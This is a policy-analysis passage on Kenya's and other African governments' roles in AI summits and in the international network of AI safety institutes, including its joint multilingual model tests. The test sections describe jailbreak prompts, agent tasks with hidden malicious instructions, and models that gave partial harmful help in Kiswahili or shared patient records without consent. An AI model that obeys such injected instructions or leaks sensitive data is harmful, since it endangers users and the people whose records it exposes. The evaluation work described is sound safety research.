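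*The AI Action Summit 2025* (2025), by the development consultancy Dalberg, concluded that African nations "took a prominent role" in Paris. This is fair compared with Seoul, where one African government attended, but it applies more to the work on access to AI than to the work on severe risks, a subject the Paris statement largely dropped.

### New Delhi

The Week's *PM to inaugurate expo opening ceremony of India AI Impact Summit* (2025) reported in December that India hoped to receive 15 to 20 heads of state or government and more than 50 ministers. India expected a large turnout from the global South, including many African and Latin American countries.

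Two days before the summit, the Indian government announced that leaders from 20 countries and ministerial delegations from more than 45 would attend (High Commission of India, Colombo, *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). This forecast was close to the overall turnout. Only two of the 20 announced leaders were African, whereas representation in proportion to the number of African countries would have meant five or six.

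IANS's *Spain, Mauritius, Seychelles leaders arrive in Delhi to attend AI Impact Summit* (2026) confirms that Ramgoolam, the prime minister of Mauritius, and Pillay, the vice president of Seychelles, both arrived. Nalwoga incorrectly described them as heads of state, though Mauritius has a separate president and Pillay is only the vice president.

Seychelles and Mauritius may have sent such senior representatives more because of their ties with India than because of AI. According to News On AIR (2026), India's public broadcaster, the Indian foreign ministry greeted Seychelles as a "close and longstanding maritime partner" and said that Ramgoolam's visit would strengthen ties between India and Mauritius. A leader may accept an invitation to a summit mainly to meet the host. Kenya, the only African country in the international network, sent a minister, but that does not mean Seychelles cares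 more about advanced AI than Kenya does.

Nalwoga counts four African governments that sent ministers, which would be fewer than one in ten of the ministerial delegations India had announced, though her count may be incomplete. The other African governments that endorsed the declaration may have sent less senior officials, or may have endorsed it without attending, as Kenya and Nigeria apparently did with the Seoul statement.

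Rwanda had the most substantial African role that Nalwoga reported. It co-chaired the working group on human capital, which covered the skills people need for AI. A co-chair can influence the agenda and the first draft months before ministers meet. But Rwanda shared control with the host, India, which chaired all seven working groups, each with foreign co-chairs, as the Carnegie Endowment noted. The final declaration takes note of a guide to training workers, which was within the group's subject. Rwanda may have influenced this, but a summit with a working group on skills would probably have produced something similar anyway.

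Nalwoga's main complaint was that African voices were "largely absent from high-level sessions" and that the organisers had sidelined the continent's researchers, companies and civil society groups. African speakers had an hour on the evening of 20 February to discuss what safe and trusted AI would mean for the continent. In that session, summarised in Digital Watch Observatory's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Thigo warned against systems that take African data and leave countries dependent on foreign suppliers. A panel about Africa does not really answer her complaint, which was about the sessions where governments discussed other subjects.

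The host also seems to affect which African governments are prominent. In Modern Diplomacy's *The AI Revolution Is Reshaping the World*, Vikramaditya Shrivastava argues that a few English-speaking states often represent the continent at AI summits. This fits Bletchley, where all three African governments were from Commonwealth countries, but not Paris, which involved Mauritania, Morocco, Senegal and Togo, where French is widely used in government. In New Delhi, the two most senior Africans came from Indian Ocean islands.

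### The expert panel of the International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments backed a regular scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Each country that Britain had invited could nominate a member of the report's advisory panel, which has given Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda one continuing role between summits.

The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* includes Mary Kerema, a deputy director in Kenya's technology ministry; Olubunmi Ajala, an adviser to Nigeria's minister; and Crystal Rugege, who runs Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. They hold three of the 30 national seats. Australia and the Philippines had not yet filled theirs. The UN, the OECD and the EU also have seats, but the African Union does not.

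Panel members comment on drafts. Under the original rules, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the panel should meet at least twice for each report. Bengio, as chair, makes the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. A member who still disagrees with a near-final draft can ask for the objection to appear in a footnote or an appendix. Members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries.

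Bengio and colleagues state that in 2026 the panel "provided technical feedback only", so the seats let the three governments see the evidence early and comment on it, but give them no veto. None of the writers they list works at an African institution, though African organisations, including the African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi, reviewed drafts. Jane Munga, a former adviser to Kenya's technology ministry, was a senior adviser to both the 2025 and 2026 editions of the report, according to Just Security's *Jane Munga*. Munga now works for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and advised as an individual expert, so her role does not count as a second Kenyan seat.

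The rules called for a review of the panel's membership after every summit. Morocco and Senegal signed the Paris statement, and Morocco helped found Current AI, but the 2026 edition still lists nominees from only three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Britain's choice of guests in 2023 apparently still determines which African governments can comment on the drafts.

Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, after what they call extensive consultation, and dropped the earlier edition's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. Segun and colleagues consider bias one of the main dangers of AI in Africa, because developers train most leading models on Western data. The three African nominees may have objected to the change, or they may have supported it because they expected a new UN scientific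 panel to cover those subjects.

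## Kenya's membership of the network and its institutions at home

Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes as a founding member in November 2024, even though it had no safety institute. Nigeria and Rwanda have much the same record as Kenya at the summits, but neither belongs to the network. Membership puts Kenyan officials in regular contact with the governments that test frontier models. How much testing Kenya can do itself depends on the offices, money and experts it has at home.

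### The founding meeting in San Francisco

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the US Department of Commerce's *FACT SHEET*, the members announced a mission statement, the results of a first joint model test, a statement on assessing risk, and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and audio.

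The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety". The members planned to work together on research, testing and common ways of interpreting test results, and to include countries in every region and at every level of development. These shared aims do not require any member to run a set number of tests or spend a set amount.

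The members' description of themselves at the start of the statement, as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation", helps explain how Kenya could join. A government didn't need a dedicated institute, so it could qualify by giving the job to an existing office. That office only had to "facilitate" evaluation, which might mean arranging for a university to do it.

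Two months earlier, the US government had used stricter wording in the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024), which said it expected experts from each member's safety institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". It is hard to see which Kenyan office would have met that description. The looser wording also suited other founders. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), written just before the meeting, noted that neither Australia nor Kenya had clearly stated whether it would set up an institute. France had an evaluation programme run by two research institutions, but the French government had not yet named it as its institute.

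CSIS thought the network should be open to more countries, partly because developing countries might notice risks that existing members had missed. But it suggested that newcomers should first show "a minimum degree of expertise and capacity". Kenya joined before anyone had set such a requirement and might not have met it.

Members had equal responsibilities by default, and they decided by consensus or let each government opt in to a project. CSIS wanted members who contributed more money and expertise to have more say. It expected the American, British and Singaporean institutes to do more of the work, while Kenya and Australia contributed "through more specialized ways". The existing arrangement is better for Kenya because it gives a country with few testers the same formal standing as Britain.

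### Why Kenya was invited

Kenya was the only founder that had not signed the Seoul Statement of Intent, the leaders' plan for the network. Germany and Italy had signed but were not founders. According to CSIS, both were potential members until September 2024, when the US government announced that Kenya would "instead" be the final member for the time being. Germany and Italy may have been content to let the EU represent them, although France joined separately.

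NIST, the American standards agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, dates that announcement to 18 September in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). The announcement gives no reason for choosing Kenya. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, spoke only of coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners".

The best clue is a partnership that Raimondo announced in Nairobi with Eliud Owalo, then Kenya's technology minister, on 24 April 2024, four weeks before the Seoul summit. In the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence, Facilitating Data Flows*, the two sides planned to look for areas of cooperation on AI, "including potential engagement with the U.S. AI Safety Institute". Raimondo's department was responsible for that institute and later co-hosted the network's first meeting. So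 the people who announced Kenya's membership in September had already discussed working with Kenya on AI safety.

In a passage on data transfers, the same statement recognises the need to include African countries' perspectives when governments develop "international mechanisms". It does not extend this reasoning to AI testing, though American officials could easily have done so.

The official text of the agreement contains no plan to establish an AI safety institute, although The Star's *Kenya, US announce joint digital partnership* (2024) reported that it would "see the establishment of the AI Safety Institute". The only institute the text mentions is the American one, which already existed, and the two governments specified that the statement created no binding obligations.

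President Ruto visited Washington a month later. On 23 May, two days after the leaders' session in Seoul, he and President Biden issued a joint statement that included a strategic dialogue on AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the purpose of the dialogue was closer cooperation on "safe and secure AI systems". The White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President William Ruto of Kenya* (2024) describes the two countries' partnership as growing "from a regional to global one". Biden also announced a plan to make Kenya a major non-NATO ally, the first in sub-Saharan Africa, according to DW's *Biden says Kenya in line to be 1st sub-Saharan non-NATO ally*.

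These documents suggest that Kenya owed its place largely to its relationship with the United States, and a comparison with Rwanda supports this. Rwanda had signed the same summit texts and, unlike Kenya, is on record as attending the ministers' session in Seoul. If the organisers had chosen an African member by summit record, Rwanda would have had at least as good a claim.

Kenya's diplomacy probably helped too. The country was an original co-sponsor of the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, and it had just appointed a technology envoy. Both would have made Kenya an easy choice for American officials who wanted an African member, but neither shows who first proposed its membership, and Kenya may have asked to join.

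### Philip Thigo's role

Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024. In *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, Opoku calls the post the first of its kind in Africa and describes the envoy's office as Kenya's diplomatic mission for emerging technologies. The office sits within the Office of the President and the State Department for Foreign Affairs.

The UN secretary-general had already appointed Thigo, in October 2023, to a 39-member advisory body on AI that had five other African members. Members served as individual experts, so the seat was Thigo's rather than Kenya's, although Citizen Digital's *Kenya takes centre stage in shaping Africa’s AI future* (2025) describes Kenya itself as having served on the body.

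According to the same report, Kenya was leading negotiations on AI and data governance for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries at the UN. That is a stronger position than a seat for one expert, because a lead negotiator speaks for other governments. However, the bloc includes many countries outside Africa, so the role did not make Kenya the continent's representative.

Thigo represented Kenya in San Francisco. Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* quotes him telling a plenary session that the network should ensure "the benefits of innovation are accessible to all nations". KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reports that he warned that fragmented governance could hold back innovation. The participants spent the two days on synthetic content, tests of foundation models (general-purpose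 models on which companies build other products) and risk assessment.

Thigo, a presidential envoy, spoke for Kenya at the meeting, which the US government had described as one for technical experts. Neither report names another Kenyan delegate, though Thigo may well have brought technical experts whom the reporters did not mention.

Having one person do this work for several years has advantages. Thigo also went to the Paris and New Delhi summits, and has had time to build relationships with other governments and with AI companies. Opoku argues that countries without such an envoy depend on generalist diplomats who lack the technical knowledge to influence discussions. But much of Kenya's position may depend on one presidential appointment. The next presidential election is due in August 2027, and a new president could choose another envoy or abolish the post.

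### From an American chair to a British coordinator

The United States was the network's first chair. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and confirmed the network's change of name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says Britain became "Network Coordinator" and lists the same ten members as in 2024, including Kenya.

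The network's new name stresses measurement, which could make membership harder for Kenya to benefit from. Comparing ways of measuring a model's abilities takes people who run the tests, while diplomats can contribute to a discussion of safety principles. But Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the British institute, said the network would focus on "supporting partners to develop rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". Kenya has more to gain from such support than members with large institutes, if it has staff who can use it.

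The network met again in Seoul in 2026. Kenya's most concrete contribution so far has been to the network's joint model tests, some of which used Kiswahili. Those tests are better evidence of Kenya's technical participation than the speeches in San Francisco.

Kenya's membership also outlasted the American administration that announced it. President Trump's government has approached AI diplomacy mainly as competition with China. In June 2026, Munga wrote in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* that "a structured U.S.-Africa AI partnership has yet to emerge". Munga considers Kenya a model case for a Technology Prosperity Deal, a type of agreement that Washington has signed with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. All of these countries except Sweden belong to the network. Kenya remains a member too, but it has no such agreement with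 Washington.

### Which office in Nairobi has the mandate

The network's public lists name countries, so they do not show which Kenyan office counts as the "government mandated" one. Thigo's office is the obvious candidate because it represented Kenya at the founding. The technology ministry is also a plausible one because it agreed to the April 2024 statement about working with the American institute and is responsible for Kenya's national AI strategy.

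Whether the mandate rests with the envoy or a ministry affects what Kenya's membership can achieve. An envoy's office can negotiate and make introductions, but a ministry is better placed to hire engineers, fund a laboratory and turn test results into rules for companies. If the envoy holds the mandate, someone still has to pass the network's findings to the ministry.

Kenya's research system also has no obvious place for a testing team. Thiga (2026), in *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence*, describes a state department for science, a commission that regulates research, a research fund and an innovation agency, but no safety institute. Thiga, who directs information technology at Egerton University in Kenya, was surveying science policy and could have left out a small unit elsewhere in government, but an institute as large as the other members' would be hard to miss.

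CSIS found in 2024 that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff, mostly technical experts, and that members' annual budgets were typically around $10 million. Britain was spending about £50 million a year. The EU expected its AI Office's safety unit to have about 50 people. These figures are two years old, and testing has become more demanding since then, so a new institute would probably need more staff and money today.

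### The national strategy

The technology ministry launched the Kenya National AI Strategy 2025–2030 on 27 March 2025, after consultations that began in April 2024. Its three pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Governance, skills, investment and ethics support all three. Opoku lists health care, education, agriculture, public services and security among the priority areas.

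The government's main aim is economic. Thiga explains that it wants to turn Kenya from a consumer of AI into a net exporter of its own AI products. The strategy identifies a shortage of advanced AI experts, low investment in local research, and gaps in data and regulation. A safety institute would face the same shortages and compete with companies for experts.

A proposed AI task force would help oversee the strategy, together with universities, companies and civil society. When Thiga wrote in 2026, the government had not set a timeline for this arrangement. The task force would coordinate a national programme, and testing frontier models would need a separate team.

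The other difficulty is money. Thiga found that most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign governments and multinational companies. The National Research Fund called specifically for AI proposals in 2025, but foreign support is often larger than such programmes. Funders include Google, the Gates Foundation (through a partner organisation) and a joint UK–Kenya fund.

Foreign money can pay for useful evaluation work, but it creates a conflict of interest if the funder also makes the models being evaluated. A university group that depends on Google might find it hard to publish damaging results about Google's products. Thiga gives no indication that this has happened, but public funding would reduce the risk.

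### Law, policy and the regulatory sandbox

Kenya had no dedicated AI law when Thiga wrote. A 2023 proposal, the Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, met strong opposition from the country's technology community, and parliament did not pass it. The strategy recommends specific AI regulations because existing laws are insufficient. Later in 2026, an article by Kimaiyo was still headlined *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*.

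Two older laws address some of the risks from deploying and misusing AI. The Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", which could help someone whose loan application is rejected by a bank's software. Prosecutors can use the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 against people who misuse AI systems. Both laws are mainly useful once someone is using a system on real people or committing a crime, so neither is a substitute for testing a model's dangerous abilities before its release.

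The Communications Authority, Kenya's telecoms regulator, has a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets companies try out new products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with looser rules. These trials can help officials spot an AI service's errors in local languages or unfair treatment of Kenyan customers. But companies enter voluntarily and bring finished products. The regulator would need specialist testers and much deeper access to a frontier model to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

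Kenya does have people who could form the core of a testing team. Thiga reports that Dedan Kimathi University of Technology has moved from applying existing AI tools to research on new machine learning methods. Google, IBM and Microsoft run research laboratories in Nairobi. Some of the work there is on small models for local languages, and building such models takes many of the skills needed to evaluate them.

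### The planned declaration with Australia and Britain

In September 2026 Kenya was working on a declaration to promote cooperation on AI safety. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported that Australia and Britain were among the countries involved. Both belong to the network, and Britain coordinates it, so the declaration could strengthen Kenya's ties with governments that have more experience testing AI systems.

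However, Kenya's emphasis seems to differ from the network's. Thigo said that talks on AI safety had gained momentum after Ruto and President Macron held a session, which included child safety, at the France–Africa summit in Nairobi. Tongola's *G7, Kenya, and partners call for safer digital spaces for minors* reported that Kenya had also joined the G7 in June in a call to protect minors online.

This fits what Thigo has said about Kenya's priorities. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), he named loss of human agency, child safety and exclusion as the country's three main concerns. By loss of agency he meant people "delegating our thinking to machines", not an AI system escaping its operators' control. All three are chiefly deployment risks. Protecting children from a harmful chatbot requires some testing of how it treats a 12-year-old, for example, but much of this work can be done without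 secret knowledge or access to unreleased models. Child safety may therefore be a more realistic starting point for Kenya than biological weapons.

Kenya has also supported control of frontier AI. Ruto signed the leaders' call for it four days after the report about the declaration, so his government evidently sees no conflict between the two agendas.

The headline presents the declaration as part of an "African" initiative, but Capital FM names only Australia and Britain as partners. Other African governments are also working on the subject. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini, for example, has launched a centre for AI standards. Kenya would need these governments' agreement to present the declaration as a common African position.

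### The declaration with Anthropic

On 22 September 2026, the day after Ruto signed the leaders' call, Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic in New York. It covers skills, research, the use of AI in public services, education and health, and "AI safety and evaluation", according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). Under this umbrella agreement, ministries and agencies can develop their own projects with the company.

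The partners also recognised a need to strengthen Africa's capacity to take part in developing, evaluating and governing advanced AI. This is the closest any of Kenya's bilateral agreements comes to the work of a safety institute. But an evaluation project could range from training a few officials to giving Kenyan researchers early access to a model, depending largely on what the ministries and the company negotiate under the umbrella agreement.

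The choice of signatories suggests that diplomacy and the use of AI took priority. Abraham Korir Sing'Oei, the most senior civil servant for foreign affairs, signed for Kenya, with Thigo as a witness. Elizabeth Kelly signed for Anthropic as its head of beneficial deployments. The Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary and the foreign ministry will guide the cooperation. In April 2024, by contrast, the technology minister agreed to explore working with the American safety institute. In *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*, Nyambura emphasised the training of public servants.

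Kelly's involvement also links the declaration to the network. Kelly directed the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, when the United States brought Kenya into the network. Thigo had since met Kelly and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in Silicon Valley to discuss using frontier AI responsibly in Kenya and perhaps elsewhere in Africa, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*. Kenya's relationship with the US government may therefore have helped it form one with Anthropic.

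*Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) points out that the declaration came days after Anthropic named Kenya in a threat report. The timing does not show that the report prompted the declaration, and officials usually need more than a few days to prepare such an agreement.

Capital FM reported that Kenyan law, including its data protection and cybersecurity rules, would govern any government data used in later projects. The declaration also leaves Kenya's authority over public data unchanged. These terms protect Kenya as a customer, but an evaluator needs others, such as access to models before release and freedom to publish unwelcome results. Even a promise of access might not hold, as Britain's institute found with Anthropic in the same month.

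### Testing capacity or diplomatic standing

Kenya is arguably building capacity. It had no institute in 2024, and membership gave it a way to learn from governments that did. CSIS lists two testing toolkits that members had already produced, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot. A small Kenyan team could use such tools to test open-weight models. It could also specialise in languages and local uses that larger institutes know little about. The joint tests gave Kenya some practice at this, and the Anthropic declaration might provide money, training or access for more.

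The argument that Kenya's membership reflects its diplomatic standing is that the agreements are mostly statements of intent that presidents, diplomats or a minister agreed to. A government could sign them all without hiring anyone to test models. The April 2024 statement promised only "potential" engagement with the American institute, and the Anthropic declaration leaves the details to later projects. At home, the task force had no timeline and most research money came from abroad.

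Opoku, who runs an index of African AI governance, argues that the gap between Kenya and most African countries "isn't resources. It's coordination." This is persuasive for diplomacy, because Kenya created one office, gave it a clear job and won places in several important groups, which other African governments could do at fairly low cost. It is much less persuasive for testing, because coordination does not supply computing power or 20 technical experts. Kenya's own strategy lists a shortage of experts as an obstacle.

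The evidence so far suggests that Kenya has gained more standing than capacity, but standing can also produce results. In December 2025, governments at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi adopted a resolution Kenya had proposed on AI's environmental effects. The UN Environment Programme, which has its own staff and budget, now has to report on the subject, including AI's use of energy and water. Kenya could similarly try to persuade better-funded members of the network to test for the harms that matter most to Kenyans.

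## The network's joint tests and African languages

Members of the international network of AI safety institutes have published three joint tests of AI models. All three included Kiswahili (Swahili). Kenyan staff graded answers in two of the tests and wrote ten tasks for the most recent one. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for later joint tests and had found none by October 2026 (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

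| | Pilot | Language test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan | Singapore |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | One large closed model and one smaller open-weight model, both unnamed |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Size | Three public question sets | 699 prompts in English, over 6,000 in translation | 156 tasks per language |
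| Subject | Maths, reading, performance across languages | Privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, jailbreaking | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information |
| Grading | Known answers | One AI judge, then people | Two AI judges, then people |
| Kenya's recorded part | None | Grading and analysis in Kiswahili | The same, plus translation and ten fraud tasks |

Britain also led a separate cybersecurity strand in each of the two later exercises.

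### The pilot

The pilot was mainly a rehearsal for joint testing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the three leading institutes gave the same model the same questions and compared its scores. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore's team first measured a score of 89.9% and the American team 96.4%. The teams then compared code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and that their software picked out the final answer in different ways. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

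The original gap, found with one model and one set of English questions, was more than six percentage points. A gap of that size between two languages could therefore come from the settings.

The American institute ran the language questions alone. Llama did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Kiswahili, though the pilot report gives no scores for either. The testers had supplied worked examples only in English, which may have widened the gap. After discussing the results, members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

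### How a prompt becomes a score

The language test followed that suggestion. Members presented first results at the Paris summit, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full. Each prompt went through five steps, and errors could enter at each step.

1. **Choosing the prompt.** The testers took 699 prompts from existing collections. Of these, 251 were attempts at jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another 148 concerned privacy, and violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property had 100 each. Some prompts were harmless, to see whether a model would refuse too much. None of the collections came from Africa, so dangers specific to Kenya could be missing from the start.
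2. **Translating it.** Members used human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. An accurate translation can still spoil a test. Canada's team found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.
3. **Running it.** Singapore's staff put the prompt to both models on their Moonshot platform. They used a single run for the results in each language, although a model can answer the same prompt differently the next time.
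4. **Grading by an AI judge.** A third model decided whether the answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details anyway.
5. **Checking by a person.** A speaker of the language graded the answer too, and the person's grade counted if the two differed. Most languages had few graders. According to Japan's team, graders could also see the judge's verdict and which model had written the answer, which may have influenced them.

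The testers then calculated the share of answers that people accepted (the acceptability rate) and the share on which the judge and the person disagreed (the discrepancy rate).

### The Kiswahili results in the language test

People accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's across all the languages. Acceptance rates were usually slightly lower in other languages than in English, by 10 to 15 percentage points at most. The models did worst on jailbreaking. At least one of them gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts in Kiswahili, but the same was true in Japanese and Korean, which have far more text available for training.

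The choice of model mattered more. In Kiswahili, the two models' acceptability rates differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category of harm. Vij and colleagues did not reveal which model did better, so a Kenyan hospital or bank cannot use the result to choose between them.

The Kenyan team also described failures that a single percentage does not show. Models mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the prompt or answered a different question. Sometimes a model refused in English but in Kiswahili gave partial help before refusing.

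One of the Kenyan team's examples of the AI judge's behaviour shows how hard such answers are to grade. A prompt in Kiswahili asked what to do when someone had hacked an e-tax account, and the model explained how to view the account's tax transactions. The judge marked this unacceptable, and the team noted that the model had not directly answered the question. The verdict was defensible under the test's rules, which required an acceptable answer to be relevant as well as safe, but the answer was unhelpful rather than harmful. If the human grader agreed with the judge, the model's misunderstanding would have lowered Kiswahili's score in the same way as instructions for a crime.

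The judge also made simpler mistakes, such as classifying an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as "no refusal". Even so, the judge and the Kenyan graders seem to have disagreed fairly rarely about acceptability. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with a discrepancy rate above 5%, of which Japanese had the highest, at 18.9%.

### Testing AI agents

After testing how models answer questions, members tested AI agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out tasks such as reading a file or sending money. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that members translated 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools into each of eight languages, including Kiswahili. Kenya's ten tasks dealt with phishing, impersonation and other fraud, and made up about an eighth of the fraud tasks.

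Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and an agent passed by refusing. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction, which it had to ignore. The rest were innocent but risky, for example because the user had asked for a message to go to someone whose name matched several contacts. The pass rates published for Kiswahili correspond to these numbers of tasks:

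| Kind of task | Model A (larger, closed) | Model B (smaller, open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 31 of 93 | 12 of 93 |
| Innocent request, hidden malicious instruction | 30 of 38 | 12 of 38 |
| Innocent but risky request | 18 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| **All tasks** | **79 of 156 (50.6%)** | **31 of 156 (19.9%)** |

Both models often failed in every language. Model A averaged about 46% across the nine languages and did slightly better than that in Kiswahili. Model B averaged about 23% and did slightly worse than that in Kiswahili. Together, the two models passed about 40% of tasks in English and 35% in Kiswahili. Seah and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences, because each result comes from a single run and two percentage points is only about three tasks.

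In Kiswahili, Model A passed all 13 fraud tasks that contained a hidden instruction. In the Japanese team's results, neither model passed more than 31% of these tasks in English or 23% in Japanese. Model A was probably not that much safer in Kiswahili. Agents sometimes treated a hidden instruction as ordinary text, so they could avoid the harmful action without recognising the danger. Translation errors also broke some of the simulated tools. Graders could leave a task unscored if a technical failure made safety impossible to judge, but some did so more readily than others, and the Kenyan graders may have applied the rules differently.

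The Kenyan team's descriptions of individual failures may be more useful than the totals. Model A, generally the safer of the two, shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented. Kenya's health ministry could test for this failure before buying a system.

The AI judges did much worse than in the language test. In Kiswahili they disagreed with people on 37.7% and 41.6% of tasks, among the highest rates for any language. One of the judges officially supported only English, and judging a whole series of actions is harder than judging one answer. Part of the increase in disagreement may also reflect a better method, since the organisers now kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet. Whatever the cause, automatic grading of agents in Kiswahili was not reliable enough to use without people who speak the language.

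### What Kenya contributed

Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each of the network's ten members had done. Kenya's role grew between the language test and the agent test. Kenya and France were the only members outside the leading group to write new tasks for the agent test. France also ran models, whereas Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and scored them by its own rules. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise, though they note that the reports may not mention everything participants did.

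There is no record of Canada running models either, so a shortage of money is not the only possible explanation. Both countries may have chosen to concentrate on languages and analysis.

Adan and colleagues classify Kenya's part in both tests as "extractive collaboration", in which African participants supply labour, data or some of the design while outsiders control the equipment. This fairly describes who ran the tests, but "extractive" seems too strong. Kenyan staff wrote their own analysis and received credit as authors. The prompts from the language test are also public and both models have open weights, so Kenya could repeat the test without anyone's permission if it had enough computing power. Repeating the agent test would be harder because it included a closed model.

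The reports also add to what is known about Kenya's domestic capacity. They credit the Kiswahili sections to "Kenya AISI", and Adan and colleagues believe it has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years, but no dedicated computing power. The name alone is weak evidence of an institute, since Thiga listed none and the network does not require one. But the same four contributors, whom Adan and colleagues identify as Kenyan from the order of the names, appear in both reports, so Kenya seems to have at least a small group with experience of grading models and writing tests.

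Having an African member probably affected which languages the network tested. The pilot covered Yoruba, spoken mainly in Nigeria, and Kiswahili. For the later tests, members used languages in which their own institutes had fluent speakers, and of these two only Kiswahili remained. A language can be included without its country being a member, as the agent test covered Hindi and Telugu although India does not belong to the network. Another member could have hired Yoruba speakers, but none did.

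### The principles agreed in San Diego

When members met in San Diego in December 2025, they drew more general lessons from their work. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which they agreed:

- Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they design a test.
- They should explain their methods so that others can repeat the work.
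- They should decide whether to measure a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly.
- They should check the quality of both the design and the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- They should make results more robust, with estimates of uncertainty and realistic conditions.
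- They should consider different languages and cultures, because "safeguards may work differently depending on where and how a system is used".

The last point is the most important for African governments, and the joint tests support it. But members agreed only that considering languages and cultures "may require" multilingual tests, which leaves each evaluator to decide when English is enough. They did not set a minimum number of languages or promise to pay for any tests. Kenya can still cite the principle when it asks for tests in Kiswahili, and governments outside the network can cite it when they ask a company which languages it has tested.

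The joint tests came before these principles and do not fully meet them. The published Kiswahili scores come from single runs and have no estimates of uncertainty. Repeating the runs would be one of the easiest ways to improve the tests.

Members left five questions open:

- Should every evaluation start from a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm in the real world?
- Which measurements should come first when money, staff and time are short?
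- How much should evaluators publish when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability?
- How flexible should templates for reports be?
- How should evaluators test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them?

The difference between testing a model and testing a whole system matters particularly to countries that mostly import AI. For example, a Kenyan patient might use a health service's chatbot, which combines a model with instructions, records and other software. The model's score in Kiswahili may be a poor guide to how safe the chatbot is.

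### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first detailed guidance in July 2026. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) argues that businesses and governments, including those outside the network, will need good evaluators to decide how to adopt AI. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance covers tests that a computer can repeat and score without a person judging each answer. Another language model often does the scoring.

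Automated tests appeal to small institutes because they are cheap to repeat whenever a company releases a new model. But scoring by AI judges was the weakest part of the Kiswahili agent test. A Kenyan team that adopted the method would first need to compare the AI judge's scores with those of Kiswahili speakers on a sample of answers, and keep checking them as the models changed.

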